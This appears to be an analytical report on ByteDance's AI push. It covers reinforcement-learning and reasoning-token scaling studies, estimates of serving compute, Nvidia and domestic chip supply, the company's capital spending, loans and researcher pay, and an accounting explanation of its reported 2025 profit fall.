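Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of time on GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, to measure how success rates rise with reinforcement learning. They fitted an S-shaped curve that flattens out at a ceiling. The share of the possible gain that a model has made after compute C is 1/(1 + (M/C)^b), where M is the compute at which it has made half the gain and b sets how steeply the curve rises.

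If b is 1, a developer that uses ten times M gets 91% of the possible gain, and another tenfold increase brings that to 99%. By then the developer would do better to look for a method with a higher ceiling. Khatri's team found several. Calculating the model's last layer more precisely, for instance, raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Other popular changes only made the model reach the same ceiling sooner.

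Early reinforcement learning also used much less compute than pre-training. Khatri and colleagues put the compute for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run for R1-Zero, a version of R1, at 3.75% of the model's pre-training compute. After two tenfold increases, reinforcement learning would use more compute than pre-training.

Seed has published a detailed study of how longer reasoning affects a model's performance. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 36-billion-parameter model on competitive programming and tested it on 456 hard problems. During training, the model's answers grew longer, and its success rate rose by about the same amount each time their length doubled.

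That route soon required too much computing power. In the usual design, a model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons roughly quadruples when the text doubles in length. When answers averaged 100,000 tokens, a single training step took about four hours on 256 GPUs.

The researchers therefore divided the thinking into shorter pieces. The model wrote a solution, judged it eight times, and revised it if any judgement was negative, for up to 16 rounds. In the largest version, 16 of these chains ran in parallel and the system chose the solution with the most favourable judgements.

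| Average tokens per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 60,000 | 34% |
| 160,000 | 49% |
| 500,000 | 55% |
| 7.6 million | 61% |

The first step added 15 points with less than three times the tokens, while the last added six with 15 times the tokens. OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 solved 46% at its high reasoning setting, so a fairly small model could overtake it by reasoning for longer. But the small model used more than 120 times as many tokens per problem in its longest attempt as in its shortest. Even if the price of a token fell by 90%, the longest attempt would still cost over 12 times what the shortest had cost before the price fell.

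The system was weakest at checking its answers. In a separate test with eight attempts per problem and no revision, at least one attempt was right for 54% of problems, but the system picked a right one for only 48%. Extra attempts are wasted if the model can't identify a good answer. Even so, programming is a favourable case because a computer can run and grade the code during training. Advice about a career or a holiday, which is closer to what many people want from an assistant, is much harder to grade.

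### Serving 180 trillion tokens a day

Longer answers also add to the cost of every request. ByteDance's figure of 180 trillion tokens a day gives some idea of the scale, but the company hasn't published enough to show how many chips it uses for them. The following estimate is only an illustration. It assumes that:

- the average model uses 20 billion parameters for each token (many large models contain far more but activate only some of them at a time);
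- each of these active parameters needs two operations per token, with nothing added for comparing tokens with one another;
- each chip performs 176 trillion operations a second, the rate per GPU in ByteDance's largest MegaScale test, or about 55% of the chip's maximum;
- demand is even throughout the day, and the service never reuses earlier work.

Each token then takes 40 billion operations, so a day's tokens take 7.2 × 10^24. Dividing that by 86,400 seconds, and then by 176 trillion operations per second per chip, gives about 470,000 chips.

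The true number could be several times higher or lower. Chips usually reach lower utilisation when serving a model than when training one, because they produce an answer token by token and often wait for data from memory. Jiang and colleagues found such a memory limit when serving TokenMixer-Large, though its training was limited mainly by arithmetic. The estimate rises to about 1.3 million chips at 20% utilisation. It falls to about 120,000 if utilisation stays at 55% but the average model uses only 5 billion parameters per token. Newer chips would also lower the estimate, because they are considerably faster than the MegaScale chips, which belong to Nvidia's Ampere generation from 2020. Reusing work on repeated prompts would lower it further, while spare capacity for busy evenings would raise it.

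A comparison with training is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the model's size or the chip. Serving takes two operations per active parameter per token, and training takes six. Serving 180 trillion tokens in a day therefore takes as much arithmetic as training the same model on 60 trillion tokens, over 40 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on.

This changes which model is worth building. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter minimizes loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers often train a smaller model on far more text because it is cheaper to run. By the corrected formula, a model half Chinchilla's size could match its loss with 2.6 times the text. Training would take 30% more compute, but serving each token would take half as much. The savings would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 20 minutes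 of use at ByteDance's June volume.

### Limited data and idle chips

Using more compute also requires more text. Under the corrected formula, each tenfold rise in compute requires about three times as many tokens, so a model with a thousand times Chinchilla's compute would need roughly 41 trillion. If its developer could find only the 1.4 trillion tokens used for Chinchilla, even an infinitely large model would remove at most 52% of the reducible loss. The formula also assumes that the additional text is as useful as the old, which becomes less likely as a developer uses up the best sources.

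ByteDance's recommenders also need a lot of data, although users supply more every day. When Jiang and colleagues enlarged a live-streaming model to 2.3 billion parameters, its accuracy rose by 0.41% with 30 days of records and 0.70% with 60 days. Reinforcement learning depends less on existing text, since the model writes its own attempts, but somebody still has to supply suitable problems. Zhang and colleagues used about 10,000 problems.

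Adding GPUs also lowered utilisation in the MegaScale tests, from 59.1% with 3,072 GPUs to 55.2% with 12,288, because the chips spent relatively more time exchanging results. Four times as many chips therefore made training 3.7 times as fast. This loss was small, and MegaScale's software more than made up for it. The widely used Megatron-LM program reached only 41.2% utilisation on the same 12,288 GPUs.

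Breakdowns also become more common as clusters grow. One of ByteDance's production runs used more than 10,000 GPUs for several weeks and restarted over 100 times. Jiang and colleagues report that MegaScale still spent more than 90% of the total time on productive training, because it found and fixed most faults automatically. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites Meta's rate of about one hardware failure every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs. With the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every 27 minutes. So far, larger clusters have made training harder to engineer but have not prevented it, at least for a company that can write this kind of software.

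### Better methods, for ByteDance and its rivals

Reaching a given level of capability also takes less compute over time, as researchers find better designs and training methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of four or five a year. The uncertainty is wide, and one of the paper's ranges runs from no improvement to a tenfold improvement.

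Improving methods limit how long a lead lasts. Suppose ByteDance reaches a level of ability with ten times the compute that a rival can afford. If methods improve fourfold a year and the rival learns of them, it can reach that level in about 20 months without buying more chips. Distillation could shorten that time. ByteDance can use the better methods too, so it may stay ahead, but only if it keeps spending.

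Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, suggest that better methods help those who spend the most on compute more than others. An earlier study estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tested many of the improvements on small models and could account for less than a hundredfold gain, even after adding estimates for other improvements. Most of the rest seemed to come from the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with the amount of compute. Allowing for this, they could account for a gain of about 3,360 times at 2023 levels of compute.

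If they are right, a laboratory with few chips gains much less from the same discoveries, which favours ByteDance over a start-up. But the evidence is thin for large models. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, so the figure for 2023 depends on a very long extrapolation. Several of ByteDance's competitors also have plenty of chips.

### Moore's law

In Sun's account, Liang bases his case for using more compute on Moore's law. Gordon Moore's original observation was about the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip, which doubled about every two years for decades. Each transistor also became cheaper, so a company could get more computing for its money by waiting.

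He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's semiconductor business, argues in a paper that this arrangement has broken down (Chinese version published by ZeR0, 2026, *华为何庭波，发表“韬定律”V2论文*). She writes that the cost per transistor has levelled off since the 7-nanometre generation of chips and is rising at the leading edge. The equipment that prints the finest patterns is very expensive, and designing one advanced chip can cost over a billion dollars.

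Huawei is hardly neutral, since it can't readily buy the most advanced equipment and is promoting another way to make progress. But its results show that chips can still improve without smaller transistors. By stacking two layers of circuits, its engineers fitted about 54% more transistors into the same area of a phone chip and cut power use by 41% at equal performance. He also expects the integration of AI hardware to rise more than a hundredfold by 2035.

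Liang may therefore be right that compute will keep getting cheaper but wrong about the reason. RankMixer supports his argument better than Moore's law does. Its 20-fold gain came from a network that kept the chips busy and from less precise arithmetic, neither of which required cheaper transistors. But such gains are harder to repeat. A chip that is already 45% busy can do at most a little over twice as much work, and when ByteDance reduced the precision again for TokenMixer-Large, serving became 1.7 times as fast.

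## What ByteDance spends on chips, data centres and researchers

Once ByteDance's software keeps its chips busy, the company can get much more compute only by buying or renting more chips. Reported figures for its 2026 spending plan rose from 160 billion yuan to more than 200 billion, and then to a possible $70 billion, or about 470 billion yuan, though they don't all measure the same thing.

### From 160 billion yuan to a possible $70 billion

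The Financial Times reported the earliest figures in December 2025, citing two people familiar with ByteDance's plans. According to SiliconANGLE's summary of that report, *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025), ByteDance spent about 150 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2025 and planned capital expenditure of 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) for 2026. The 2025 figure was an estimate because the year wasn't over. 超聚焦's column *梁汝波相信AI还是字节人？* (2026) later put it at more than 150 billion yuan but named no source, so its figure deserves no more trust than the earlier one.

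The plan to spend 160 billion yuan was preliminary. Pandaily's *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026*, which draws on the same Financial Times story, lists about 85 billion of that for AI processors. In March, Caixin's *How ByteDance Pulled Ahead in China’s AI Race* (2026) described an AI budget of nearly 160 billion yuan, with more than half for chips, 20 billion for improving language models and their applications, and 5 billion for recruiting AI specialists and funding research.

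The two accounts give the same total and the same share for chips, so they probably describe the same budget. At least one of their labels for it must be wrong, because recruitment is not capital expenditure and some of the 20 billion yuan for models probably isn't either.

Feng (2026), also citing two people, reported in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (South China Morning Post, 9 May) that the plan had grown to more than 200 billion yuan ($30 billion). One of them attributed the increase to ByteDance's growing commitment to AI and to higher memory chip prices, so part of the additional 40 billion yuan would not buy more compute.

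Eighteen days later, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that ByteDance was discussing a range for 2026 that topped out at $70 billion, more than twice Feng's figure. When The Next Web's *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* cited the $70 billion figure in September, sources still differed on whether it was a decision or only a scenario.

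Bloomberg described $70 billion as more than double the previous year's capital spending, but it is more than triple the Financial Times figure of about $22 billion for 2025. Bloomberg's sources were probably using a larger total, perhaps one that included spending on things other than AI.

丁 (2026), in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*, mentions reports that ByteDance could put up to $100 billion into AI in 2027 if economic and business conditions stay good. 丁 doesn't name the outlet, and a conditional maximum for a year that hasn't started is weak evidence of what ByteDance will spend. Feng's 200 billion yuan is the best of the 2026 figures because it was a plan and her sources compared it with the earlier one. But it only shows ByteDance's plan as of May, and actual spending may differ considerably.

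### Nvidia's chips and two governments

Most AI developers prefer GPUs designed by the American company Nvidia, but the US government has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China since 2022. It relaxed the policy on 13 January 2026 for the H200, which Nvidia began shipping in 2024, and for similar chips. Officials now consider licences for these chips case by case, subject to security conditions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The change did not extend to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

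A Chinese buyer also needs Beijing's consent, and Beijing's position has been harder to follow. Reuters reported in January that China had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026). But in May, Feng wrote that Beijing had still not allowed the imports. The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips* also reports that Washington had cleared about ten companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had shipped none. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Beijing was blocking the purchases to protect its own chip industry.

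In July Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first sizeable deliveries followed in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters story. *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (TechRepublic, 2026) attributes the same numbers to the Financial Times, so both accounts may come from one report.

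*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US allows each company up to 100,000 H200 chips, more than the 75,000 reported earlier, but that most of them must stay outside mainland China. ByteDance can therefore own far more H200s than it can use there.

Ten thousand H200s would cover about 7% of the computing load of serving Doubao's daily tokens. That load was estimated at 470,000 chips of a 2020 model, and an H200 can do roughly three times as much arithmetic per second as one of those. At a hypothetical $30,000 each, the H200s would cost $300 million, less than 3% of the 85 billion yuan planned for AI processors, so ByteDance has to spend most of that budget on other chips or on chips it keeps abroad. Pandaily reports that the company could raise its total spending significantly if it gained access to more advanced chips, which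 suggests that supply limits ByteDance's spending at least as much as money does.

### Chinese chips and ByteDance's own

One alternative is to buy Chinese chips. Feng reports that ByteDance gave them a larger share of its 2026 budget, partly to reduce its political risk and partly because Beijing wants companies to buy them.

ByteDance also designs its own chips. It started in 2020 and now has more than 1,000 people doing this, according to 鲍 in *字节跳动亮出算力底牌，自研CPU定档2027年量产*. More than 500 of them work on AI chips, mainly an inference chip code-named SeedChip. The company plans to produce at least 100,000 inference chips in 2026 and might later raise that to 350,000.

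That is ten times the August delivery of H200s, but chip counts mean little without the chips' speeds. Chips built for inference are also of little use for training. The analysts 鲍 cites expect ByteDance to keep buying high-end GPUs for training and to use its own chips to hold down the cost of each extra request, which seems a sensible division.

A server also needs a CPU, a general-purpose processor that runs ordinary software and sends work to the AI chips. ByteDance buys its CPUs mainly from Intel and AMD, which had raised prices by 10% to 35% in the months before 鲍 wrote. ByteDance began using an early version of its own CPU internally at the end of 2025. It plans to finish designing the next version by early 2027 and start mass production in the second half of that year.

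The timetable looks optimistic. 鲍 says a chip normally takes 18 to 24 months to go from finished design to mass production, which would mean mid-2028 at the earliest. But 鲍 gives more weight to ByteDance's record, since several of its earlier chips worked at the first attempt. The team may also send a trial version to the factory before the design is final. The team was still choosing between two instruction sets, which define the commands a processor understands. Arm's is well established but needs a licence, while RISC-V is free to use.

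ByteDance is working with the American chip company Qualcomm, partly to get manufacturing capacity at TSMC in Taiwan. By designing its own chips, ByteDance can avoid paying Intel's prices and some of Nvidia's, but it is still subject to American policy because US export rules also restrict what TSMC may make for Chinese customers.

One other line of chips handles video, and another moves data between servers. The data chips could matter for large clusters, where MegaScale's chips lost time exchanging results. 鲍 expects ByteDance to combine the CPU with both of these lines and SeedChip in its servers, so that less hardware sits idle.

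The Next Web reports that ByteDance has also been paying more than $1 billion a year to use models from OpenAI, a competitor, through Microsoft's cloud.

### Rented buildings at home and abroad

Data centres are easier to get than chips, at least in China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracks more than 1,000 Chinese facilities and puts their total capacity at over 24 gigawatts (GW) of electric power. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The paper estimates that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the total, or 5 GW, and rents nearly all of it. That capacity also runs Douyin and the company's other services, so only part of it is used for AI.

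Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt (MW) data centre in under a year. Many older sites are partly empty because their owners built them for many small tenants, while the large halls that AI needs are scarce. Everlyn and colleagues also cite chip export restrictions as a constraint, but companies are still building AI data centres and filling them quickly despite both problems.

鞭牛士's *分析称字节跳动占用中国五分之一数据中心容量* (2026), The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over 30 billion for AI expansion* and 凤凰网科技 report these projects, the last of them citing Bloomberg:

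| Place | Reported size | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| China, rented from the operator VNET | 500 MW | Contract signed in 2026 |
| Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | 5 to 6 GW | Talks in September 2026 |
| Datong, Shanxi | $614 million | Under way |
| Thailand | $25 billion | Planned |
| Finland | $1.2 billion | Planned |
| Pecém, Brazil, first phase | 300 MW, $10 billion | Under construction |
| Pecém, second phase | Larger than the first | Seeking a developer in November 2026 |
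| Elsewhere in Brazil | Similar | Early talks in November 2026 |

Adding these amounts to the capital expenditure figures would give a misleading total. The first phase at Pecém costs about $33 million per megawatt. At that price, 5 GW in Ulanqab would cost more than $160 billion, over twice the highest reported figure for ByteDance's 2026 spending. Building in China is cheaper, but the talks must still cover several years of work. When ByteDance rents a data centre, the landlord pays for the building and its power equipment, and ByteDance pays mainly for the servers.

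Capacity abroad lets ByteDance use H200s that it can't bring into China and serve TikTok and Dola users from closer locations. Pecém qualifies for tax relief only if it serves customers outside Brazil, so ByteDance is discussing a separate site for Brazilian customers. Everlyn and colleagues expect the capacity that large Chinese companies lease overseas to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 GW. That excludes hundreds of thousands of GPUs that the companies rent from Western cloud providers. This rent also doesn't count as capital expenditure, so the headline figures understate how much compute ByteDance pays for.

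### Advertising cash and a $29.6 billion loan

Advertising and shopping on Douyin and TikTok pay for most of this spending. Bloomberg's sources expected ByteDance to cover much of the $70 billion from its 2025 profit of roughly $50 billion, though other reports give very different profits for that year. The difference of about $20 billion is about the same as the amount ByteDance was trying to borrow in June.

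According to 丁, banks offered more than that, over $30 billion, and by early September ByteDance had raised the loan to $29.6 billion, its largest ever abroad. The previous one, in 2024, was for $10.8 billion. Citigroup and JPMorgan coordinated the new loan, which runs for three years and can be extended to five. The lenders were still confirming their shares in early September, but 董's *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta* later described the loan as complete.

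The interest rate starts at 0.68 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight borrowing in dollars, down from 0.85 points above it on ByteDance's previous offshore loan. If SOFR were 4%, the interest would be about $1.4 billion a year, which is small compared with a net profit of $20 billion in six months.

ByteDance said only that the money was for general corporate use. The Next Web takes this to mean data centres and says the company couldn't pay for its plans from operating cash flow alone. Whether that is right depends on which spending plan it means. If ByteDance earned as much in the second half of 2026 as in the first, its net profit for the year would be $40 billion, enough for a $30 billion plan but far short of a $70 billion one. Operating cash flow should be higher than net profit, because depreciation reduces profit without using cash. ByteDance also has other uses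 for its cash, such as share buybacks, and other sources of it, including $6 billion from selling the game developer Moonton.

### Alibaba, Tencent and Meta

The combined capital expenditure of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu was $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the year before, according to Everlyn and colleagues. Feng's figure for ByteDance averages $7.5 billion a quarter, slightly more than a third of that. At $70 billion a year, ByteDance would spend $17.5 billion a quarter, nearly as much as the three combined. 超聚焦 wrote in July that $70 billion exceeded the three companies' total, but at their second-quarter pace they would spend $80 billion in a year.

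Tencent may since have begun spending faster than ByteDance's May plan called for. 中财网's *阿里腾讯字节加码算力投入* (2026) reports that third-quarter capital expenditure rose by 60% at Alibaba and 527% at Tencent. Tencent spent about 13 billion yuan in the same quarter of 2025, so the increase implies roughly 80 billion yuan. ByteDance's 200 billion yuan plan averages 50 billion a quarter.

These figures all refer to capital expenditure, but they aren't fully comparable. The listed companies report what they have spent on everything, while Feng's figure is planned spending on AI. The listed companies also build some of their own data centres, so the same capital expenditure buys ByteDance more chips and fewer buildings.

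Meta is the closest match in size. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $117 billion, according to 董, compared with ByteDance's $120 billion. In January Meta forecast capital expenditure of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year, including some lease payments. If both companies' revenue stayed level in the second half, the low end of Meta's forecast would be 49% of its annual revenue. ByteDance's spending would be about 12% of its annual revenue using Feng's figure and 29% using Bloomberg's highest.

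### Researchers

ByteDance raised pay as it raised spending on chips. In December 2025 it told employees worldwide that the bonus pool for that year's performance reviews, including stock options, would grow by 35%, according to Sun. It also raised the bottom and top of the pay range at every level. The budget for salary increases went up "1.5 times", which literally means to 2.5 times the previous budget but is often used to mean 1.5 times.

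Liang told staff in January that ByteDance regards spending on people as an investment, and that when it earns a good return, the business does well and employees are paid more. He wanted pay to stay ahead of the top tier in every major market. Caixin reports that Meta, OpenAI and Tencent were making aggressive offers to AI researchers, and that Meta made some of its offers to ByteDance staff.

Caixin also reports that ByteDance first introduced virtual equity in late 2025. Seed's staff can receive a kind called "Doubao shares". A virtual share entitles an employee to money based on the employer's valuation, usually without a vote or any right to sell to outsiders. Its worth depends largely on how long someone must stay before the shares vest, or become theirs to keep, and on what the company pays to buy them back. In a hypothetical scheme, an employee receives 1,000 units valued at 10 each,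 and a quarter of them vest every year. If she leaves after two years, when the company values a unit at 15, it buys back 500 of them for 7,500 and cancels the rest. Such a scheme rewards people for staying and for the success of one product, but it leaves them dependent on their employer's valuation.

Researchers remain cheap compared with the chips they use. Even if Seed's 300 or so permanent staff cost an average of $2 million each, a deliberately high guess, the bill would be $600 million, less than 3% of a 160 billion yuan budget. Economising on them would make little sense, because they decide how to use the rest.

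Having plenty of chips can also help a company hire researchers whom it couldn't attract on salary alone. Zhou Chang, who had led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, joined ByteDance in 2024 and cited a lack of computing resources at Alibaba, according to Caixin.

### Whether it is too much

Banks have lent ByteDance nearly three times as much as in 2024, at a lower margin. The Next Web considers the lending sensible because ByteDance is borrowing against businesses that already produce cash, and contrasts it with the $40 billion that the Japanese investor SoftBank borrowed in March to fund its stake in OpenAI. Banks care mainly about being repaid within five years, and Douyin could repay the loan even if every yuan spent on AI were wasted. The terms therefore show that ByteDance can afford the spending, but they are little evidence of whether it is wise.

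Falling margins are the main evidence on the other side. 凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026), following The Information, reports that net profit fell from 26% of revenue in 2023 to 21% in 2024 and about 16.7% in the first half of 2026, and attributes the lower profit mainly to AI spending. Had the margin stayed at 21%, ByteDance would have earned about $5 billion more in those six months. That is a substantial cost for a business whose AI sales were running at about $4 billion a year in July, and little of the depreciation on the latest chips has appeared in the accounts yet. All three of ByteDance's listed Chinese rivals had negative free cash flow in the second quarter, meaning they spent more on operations and investment than their operations brought in.

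The Next Web also notes that restrictions on Nvidia's chips make the same amount of compute more expensive for ByteDance to assemble. Turning compute into intelligence, as Liang proposes, could therefore cost ByteDance more than it costs Western competitors such as Google.

Spending 200 billion yuan looks prudent. ByteDance can pay for it out of profit, the sum is modest compared with Meta's spending, and Douyin's ranking models could use some of the chips if demand for assistants fell short of expectations. Spending $70 billion is much harder to justify while the company can't bring most of its licensed Nvidia chips into China, because it would have to spend the extra money on less capable chips or on data centres far from Doubao's users.

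## Why the reported profit for 2025 fell, and whether the strategy explains it

ByteDance's net profit for 2025 fell by more than 70% on one measure and rose by 27% on another. A rise in investors' valuation of the company explains the fall much better than AI spending does. Most early reports blamed AI spending, but the sums involved are far too small. AI spending probably mattered more in the first half of 2026, when profit slipped even though revenue grew by about 30%.

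### Three figures for one year

In December 2025 ByteDance seemed to be finishing a record year. According to Bloomberg's *TikTok Owner ByteDance on Track for $50 Billion Profit in 2025* (2025), it had earned about $40 billion in the first three quarters and had already beaten its internal target for the year.

On 20 April 2026, Chinese media reported that ByteDance's net profit for 2025 had fallen by more than 70%. Index.vn names 36Kr and Securities Times among the outlets that covered the results. Caixin attributed the fall to AI spending without qualification in its headline, *ByteDance's Profit Plunges 70% on Aggressive AI Spending* (2026). In *ByteDance profit drops over 70% as AI spending surges*, Lv and Yang each cited an unnamed person who blamed heavy spending on chips, infrastructure and model development in the second half of the year. The two accounts are so alike that they may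 well come from the same person or document.

The outlets disagreed on how official the figures were. Caixin wrote that ByteDance had disclosed its operating data that day, but Lv wrote that ByteDance had not confirmed the numbers. Yang got no reply from the company.

Lv estimated the 2025 profit by applying the reported fall of "more than 70%" to a 2024 profit of $33 billion, and got about $9 billion. According to Index.vn, the South China Morning Post did the same and got about $10 billion. A fall of exactly 70% would leave $9.9 billion, so a larger fall would leave less than that.

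The third figure, from September, is The Information's $42 billion, a rise of 27%. Its sources also put revenue growth at 29%, according to 凤凰网's *因AI投入加大，消息称字节跳动今年上半年利润降至200亿美元* (2026).

The sources agree much more closely on revenue than on profit. According to the April reports, sales grew by nearly 20% in China and nearly 50% abroad, where TikTok Shop's sales rose by almost 70%. Since sales abroad made up about 25% of the total in 2024, those rates imply overall growth of about 27%, close to The Information's 29%. Both sets of sources had probably seen genuine figures, so the difference in profit more likely comes from how they measured it than from made-up numbers.

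This also makes the $9.9 billion doubtful, because it comes from applying the 70% fall to The Information's $33 billion profit for 2024. A 27% rise from the same $33 billion gives The Information's $42 billion for 2025. If the 70% fall follows different accounting rules, it starts from a different 2024 profit, and applying it to $33 billion mixes two measures. The $9.9 billion is still useful as a rough test of the AI explanation, but nobody has reported it as ByteDance's actual profit.

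### Li Liang's reply

Li Liang, a vice-president of ByteDance's Douyin Group, responded to the reports in a post the same day. According to The Standard, he said the 70% figure was calculated under International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), the accounting rules most countries outside the United States use for listed companies, and reflected changes in preferred-stock and option-related costs as well as rising investment in new businesses. Without the changes in those costs, he said, both revenue and profit had grown.

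Li accepted that ByteDance's operating margin, its operating profit as a share of revenue, had fallen in the second half. He said this was because Douyin's e-commerce was growing more slowly and the company was investing more in new businesses, but that the drop was not as steep as reported.

In Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026), Li said the fall came mainly from preferred stock and options and that the margin had dipped only slightly. This is a stronger claim than in The Standard's version, where he doesn't rank the causes. Caixin still put "aggressive AI spending" in the headline above his explanation. Semafor's *ByteDance profit falls on AI spending* (2026), citing Chinese media, also reported AI spending as the cause to international readers.

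Li had an obvious interest in making the result look better, and these reports of his post give no amounts. Still, the accounting he described is common among Chinese internet companies, and ByteDance's earlier results show how large the effect can be.

### How a rising valuation becomes a loss

Investors in a start-up usually buy preferred shares, which carry rights that ordinary shares lack. Holders can normally convert them into ordinary shares when the company lists on a stock exchange. They can often also demand their money back, for instance if the company fails to list by an agreed date.

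Because the company might have to repay this money, IFRS generally treats such shares as a liability, something the company owes. Companies commonly record the liability at fair value, an estimate of what the shares would sell for. If the fair value rises, the recorded liability rises too, and the company counts the increase as a loss.

Suppose a firm sells preferred shares for 10, and they convert into a fifth of the firm, which is worth 50 at the time of the sale. Ignoring tax, the firm earns 8 a year from its business.

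1. In the first year the firm's value stays at 50. The liability stays at 10 and the firm reports a profit of 8.
2. In the second year investors raise their valuation to 80. A fifth of that is 16, so the liability rises by 6 and reported profit falls to 2, a drop of 75%.
3. In the third year the valuation stays at 80. The liability doesn't change, and reported profit returns to 8.
4. In the fourth year the valuation falls to 60 and the liability to 12. The firm records a gain of 4 and reports a profit of 12.

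The business earned 8 every year, and the revaluations took no cash out of it. Yet its reported profit was lowest in the year investors became more optimistic and highest in the year they became less so. The valuation affects profit only when it changes, so a very valuable company records no revaluation loss if its valuation was just as high a year earlier.

Pandaily's *ByteDance Did Not Lose $84.9B in 2021 as Claimed* relays a simpler example from the Chinese business outlet LatePost, in which a company's valuation rises from $10 billion to $50 billion and it records a "loss" of $40 billion. The loss would be that large only if preferred shares represented the whole company, because ordinary shares, such as those founders hold, don't create a liability.

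The same thing happened to Kuaishou, Douyin's main Chinese rival in short video, shortly before it listed in Hong Kong in February 2021. Kuaishou reported a net loss of 116.6 billion yuan for 2020. KrASIA reports that 106.8 billion yuan of this came from changes in the fair value of its preferred shares, mainly because the company had become more valuable. Kuaishou's adjusted loss, which leaves out such items, was about 7.9 billion yuan.

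In the last quarter of 2020, Kuaishou reported an operating loss of 1.4 billion yuan but a loss before tax of 19.1 billion, because the revaluation loss is recorded after operating profit. The South China Morning Post explained that the revaluation had no direct connection with the business, but the results still dampened investors' confidence.

ByteDance reported an even larger loss of this kind for 2020, when it had a net loss of $45 billion on revenue of $34.3 billion. Fox Business' *TikTok owner ByteDance's annual revenue jumps to $34.3 Billion* attributes the loss largely to a rise in the fair value of ByteDance's convertible redeemable preferred shares, which holders can convert or return for cash. The operating loss was only $2.1 billion. A company spokesperson confirmed the figures, according to BloombergQuint's *ByteDance Swings to $2.1 Billion Loss as IPO Speculation Grows*.

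In 2021 the net loss grew to $84.9 billion, and Fox Business' *TikTok parent ByteDance sees losses swell in push for growth* again points to the accounting treatment of convertible securities. ETCentric's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Sees Losses Rise but Shows Profit* puts the market-value changes on those securities at $75.6 billion, which leaves about $9.3 billion of the loss to other causes. In the first quarter of 2022 ByteDance's net loss shrank to $4.7 billion, from $29.1 billion a year earlier. ByteDance's net result had therefore already swung by tens of billions of dollars before Li blamed such a swing in 2026.

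### Options and buybacks

An option gives an employee the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Under IFRS, its cost to the company depends on how the company settles it.

If the company settles an option in shares, it estimates the option's value at the grant date and spreads that cost over the years the employee must work to earn it. Later rises in the share price don't change the cost. If the company has to pay cash, or has bought options back so regularly that it effectively owes cash, it records a liability. It revalues the liability as the share price moves and charges any increase against profit, as with preferred shares.

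ByteDance buys shares from its employees about twice a year. BNN Bloomberg's *TikTok owner ByteDance sets valuation at over US$330 billion as revenue grows* (2025) reports that it planned to pay current employees $200.41 a share in autumn 2025, 5.5% more than the $189.90 it had offered about six months earlier. An employee with a hypothetical option to buy at $150 could have made $39.90 at the earlier price and $50.41 at the later one. That gain rose 26%, almost five times the percentage increase in the share price. If ByteDance accounted for such options as debts to be settled in cash, it would have recorded an extra expense of $10.51 for each one.

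ByteDance hasn't published how it accounts for its options, so outsiders can't tell how much they contributed to the fall in profit. Excluding their cost also makes Li's adjusted result look somewhat too good. A loss on preferred shares uses no cash while the company keeps growing, but options are part of staff pay, and buying them back does use cash. Share-based pay was one reason ByteDance went from an operating profit of $684 million in 2019 to an operating loss in 2020.

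Part of the option cost may come from the AI strategy, because the larger bonus pool for 2025 included options and ByteDance was competing for AI researchers. Li counted option costs separately from investment in new businesses, but an AI researcher's options can count as both.

### ByteDance's valuation in 2025

Li's explanation works only if ByteDance's valuation rose enough during 2025. A share buyback in November 2024 valued the company at about $300 billion (Edwards, 2024). A year later the Chinese venture firm Capital Today bought a block of shares at a much higher price, according to Bloomberg's *ByteDance's Valuation Soars to $480 Billion in Share Auction* (2025). By January 2026 the valuation in private trades was back down to about $330 billion, according to CapLight data reported by The Information.

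| Date | Valuation | Transaction |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | $268 billion | Share buyback |
| November 2024 | About $300 billion | Share buyback |
| Early 2025 | About $315 billion | Employee buyback |
| Autumn 2025 | Over $330 billion | Employee buyback |
| November 2025 | $480 billion | Auction of one block of shares |
| January 2026 | About $330 billion | Private trades |

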